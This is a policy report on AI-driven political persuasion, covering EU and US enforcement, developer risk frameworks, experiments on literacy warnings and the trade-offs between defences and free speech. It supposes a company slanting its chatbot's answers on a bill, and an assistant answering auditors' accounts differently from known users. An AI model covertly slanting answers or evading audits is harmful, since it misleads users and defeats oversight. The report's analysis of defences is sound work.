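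Enforcement of the EU AI Act started with only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan (2026). National authorities enforce the rules for most systems not built by the developer of the underlying model. Governments had until August 2025 to name these authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only 8 of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

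On 24 August 2026, three weeks after getting its powers, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risks, which include harmful manipulation. But the enforcement test described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns safety incidents, not persuasion. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what had changed since (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

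A small team has good reason to start with AI systems that have broken into other people's computers. As a result, nobody yet knows how the Commission would treat a politically slanted assistant.

### American law and the loss of federal capacity

In the United States, the Constitution limits what speech legislators can ban, and courts protect political speech most strongly. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals and refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected speech.

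More than half of US states had laws on deepfakes in elections by late 2025, but such laws are vulnerable to legal challenge, as California's were. In 2024 the state banned people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI material about candidates near an election, and required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the ban for violating free speech and the platform law for conflicting with a federal statute that shields websites from liability for their users' posts.

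Narrower rules have worked better. In January 2024, robocalls using a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million under caller ID rules. The fine was for disguising who was calling, so it didn't depend on whether the message was true. A jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

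The Texas deepfake law seems to fit the video about James Talarico, which appeared two weeks before the election and showed a real person doing something he never did. A conviction can mean a year in jail, but that is no threat to someone in Russia. Americans who believed the video and reposted it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

None of these laws would stop an AI company from slanting its chatbot against a bill. A 2019 California law bans bots that hide what they are in order to influence a vote in an election, but people who use ChatGPT know that it's a bot.

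Against foreign operations, the government's main strength was information, and it has given up much of that capacity.

| Body | Work on foreign influence | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State Department's Global Engagement Center and its successor | Exposed foreign propaganda abroad | The centre closed in December 2024 when its authority lapsed, and the successor office closed in April 2025 |
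| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert operations and warned their targets | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helped election officials respond to false claims | It suspended staff who worked on disinformation in February 2025 and cut election support |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated intelligence on foreign influence | The director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that it would be wound down |

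Two fakes from Storm-1516 give some idea of the loss. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Federal agencies publicly blamed Russia the next day. When the Talarico videos appeared two years later, fact-checkers exposed them within a day and private research groups traced them to the operation, so the public wasn't much worse informed in this case. But private groups can't intercept messages between operators or warn a candidate about a video before its release, and many depend on grants and on platforms' willingness to share data.

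The EU has been moving the other way. The EEAS now wants to make influence operations harder and more expensive to run by targeting the intermediaries and service providers behind them with sanctions, police work and platform regulation. This might slow a commercial contractor more than a state agency, since contractors need bank accounts and paying customers.

### How developers classify the risk

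OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 plan for handling dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. The most serious level of persuasion risk described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text as just inside the medium level, which allowed the model's release.

The second version, from April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be immediate or irreversible and could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

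There is a case for this decision, since chatbots that move people by 10 points are far below the old framework's top level, and rules on use suit a harm that depends mostly on who is using the model. But dropping the category also ended OpenAI's commitment to test each new model against a threshold before release, which is the obvious way to notice a sudden rise in persuasiveness. A ban on campaigning by customers also doesn't restrain OpenAI itself.

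Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It defined this as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro, released two months later, did not reach that threshold. Chen and colleagues found Gemini 3 persuasive on ordinary political issues, so the threshold is evidently meant for something much stronger.

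The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, makes some of these differences less important. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so it would cover a model that is unusually good at swaying a few undecided legislators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, so OpenAI must assess in Europe a risk that it no longer tracks in its own framework. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which covers manipulation.

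Developers that sign still choose many of their own tests and thresholds, so signing doesn't settle how strict an assessment has to be. Uuk reports that in July 2026 signatories discussed clauses that would let a developer release a riskier model if competitors had already done so, and that the AI Office replied that only exceptional circumstances could justify this.

American state laws do not put similar pressure on developers. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and property damage, so an election swung by a model would not count.

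### Two trials of warnings

Orchinik and Rand tested a four-sentence AI-literacy lesson in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The lesson told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. At least half of the participants, chosen at random, read it before talking to a chatbot that usually argued against their existing view.

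In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (margin of error 36.8% to 59.5%). Some people in the Grok experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this added no detectable protection.

On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced movement by an average of 2.06 points, while people without it moved by about 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter than a half. The two estimates weight the experiments differently, and people moved by very different amounts on different topics, so neither is simply wrong. The direction of the effect is well established, but on a new topic the reduction could easily be less than half.

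Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance, so the lesson doesn't seem to work by making people suspicious of everything a chatbot tells them. Because the chatbots were arguing about contested questions with decent arguments on both sides, the experiments couldn't show whether the lesson would also make people reject a correct answer.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change their minds.

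| What people read first | Change in belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest message also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read it wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they were resisting its arguments instead of ignoring them.

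Every version of the message used true facts. Republicans read about Sam Altman's donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund. A politician could therefore use facts to make either party's voters distrust the same chatbot. In this experiment, the message made participants less willing to accept a well-supported correction and slightly reduced their general trust in AI.

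Another group read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools. This message had no detectable effect. The lesson that worked for Orchinik and Rand was just as general, but it mentioned motives and manipulation. The comparison is loose because the topics and models also differed, but it suggests that a bland notice about possible errors, like those most chatbots already display, does little against persuasion.

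Longer training may help as well. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training, and were then less likely to give in to persuasive AI in realistic scenarios. Their self-rated knowledge of AI didn't explain the effect.

The participants all talked to the chatbot right after the lesson, and researchers paid them for their attention. People might soon stop reading a notice that appears before every conversation. A company trying to persuade its users also has no reason to show them a notice unless the law requires it.

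### What each defence can stop

The other defences protect against different things, and none of them covers every threat.

| Defence | Foreign campaigns | Forged letters to officials | A company slanting its own chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account bans by AI companies | Slow down users of commercial models | Help if the sender uses such a model | No help |
| Detection by platforms | Removes obvious fake accounts | No help | No help |
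| Audits of chatbot answers | Show which falsehoods chatbots repeat | No help | The best defence available |
| Identity checks for comments | Stop some fake residents | The best defence available | No help |
| Sourcing warnings | Help with new false claims | No help | Little help |

Account bans interrupt an operation while it is still producing material, before anyone has read it. But a banned user can open another account or switch to an open-weight model, so bans hinder careless amateurs more than they hinder a state agency with its own computers.

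Platforms can see whether accounts are acting together after the material is published, but they still miss accounts that act slowly and resemble real users. Outside researchers could find some of these accounts if platforms gave them data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

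Auditors can find even fairly rare slanting by repeating the same questions. If an assistant slanted one answer in 50 about a bill, an auditor who asked 100 questions would have an 87% chance of getting at least one slanted answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Recognising that answer as slanted is harder, because there is no agreed neutral answer to compare it with. An assistant might also treat a user it has a lot of information about differently from an auditor's empty account, and an audit of last month's version is weak evidence about today's. The EU's new power to demand access to models could help with these last two problems if the AI Office had the staff to use it.

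Identity checks address the main problem in the South Coast case, letters sent without residents' consent. Planning Magazine reports that the district is considering human verification for every submission. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher at Berkeley, suggests asking for a postcode or a person's stake in the issue, and letting people comment anonymously once the agency has confirmed who they are. Kelly Hickler, a public engagement consultant, worries that asking for more than that will keep away people who fear a data leak.

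Officials could email each sender and count only the letters they confirm, but when the district contacted 172 people, only five replied, about 3%. At that rate, 20,000 letters would shrink to fewer than 600, and nobody could tell how many of the rest came from real residents who had ignored the email. Asking people to confirm as they send their letters would lose fewer letters from real residents. No identity check would stop letters from willing residents whom a chatbot had recruited.

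California's SB 1159, introduced in February 2026, would let agencies disregard comments generated by AI and clarify that AI systems aren't "members of the public". That would settle how to treat a comment signed by a bot, but it wouldn't address letters that use a real person's name without permission. It could also give agencies an excuse to ignore a resident who used ChatGPT to fix their English.

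Sourcing warnings would appear when a chatbot's answer rests on a few unknown websites. They are aimed at data voids, such as the one on the first day of the Talarico story. But the chatbot has to recognise a weak source, and Russian operations build websites that look like local newspapers to make that harder. If the warning appeared on every answer about a small town or a new bill, users would stop noticing it. A company could also slant an answer while using excellent sources, which would not trigger a warning.

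These defences work reasonably well together against foreign campaigns, because an operation has to get past several of them in a row. A company slanting its own chatbot faces only audits, which no law yet requires anyone to carry out regularly.

### Could rules against manipulation silence legitimate speech?

Since researchers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, an official with power over "manipulation" has a lot of discretion. Governments have abused similar powers. In 2022, Russia made spreading "false information" about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and used the law against people who called the invasion of Ukraine a war. The same year, Turkey introduced prison terms of up to three years for spreading misleading information, and prosecutors have used that law against journalists.

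Democracies use vague terms too. The EEAS defines foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that could harm values, procedures and political processes. It adds that the behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, but much ordinary campaigning is also intentional and coordinated. An unpopular view can also look foreign because a foreign operation has copied it, and this could happen to the views of Americans who oppose data centres.

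This objection has already changed policy. When Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, closed his department's office on foreign influence, he accused its predecessor of censoring Americans. In December 2025 his department barred five Europeans from the country, including a former EU commissioner, saying they had pressed American platforms to suppress opinions. Critics of these moves answer that most of the organisations that closed were tracking foreign governments and had no power to remove posts. That is true of their formal powers, but a company that the FBI might investigate can feel it has to comply with the bureau's requests.

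The danger is greatest for rules that depend on whether a message is true, balanced or good for society. A ban on one-sided argument would apply to lawyers, charities and newspapers as well as chatbots. The EU's ban therefore excludes factual but one-sided persuasion partly on purpose, and extending the ban to cover it would probably do more harm than leaving it out.

Rules about conduct are safer than rules about content because an authority can enforce them without judging the opinion expressed. They can prohibit signing a letter with another person's name, inventing a witness or hiding who paid for a campaign. Even these rules have drawbacks. The Supreme Court protected anonymous pamphlets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) because people with unpopular views may fear retaliation. It also ruled in 1965 that the post office couldn't require Americans to ask in writing before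 it delivered foreign communist propaganda, since they had a right to receive it. Someone who wants to read Russian state media can reasonably expect it to be labelled but not otherwise restricted.

The case for disclosure is stronger when a company slants its own assistant. The company could still oppose a bill and have its chatbot say so, as long as it told users about the slant. American courts might still object, because they are wary of laws that force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social networks report how they moderated hate speech and disinformation.

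Audits raise the same worry if a government runs them. Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" in federal agencies ties government contracts to the administration's idea of neutrality, so a company that wants those contracts has a reason to move its chatbot's answers towards the views of whoever is in power. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite the order as a sign that chatbots are becoming a partisan issue. Independent auditors who publish their questions and all the answers would be much harder to use in that way, because readers could judge the supposed slant for themselves.
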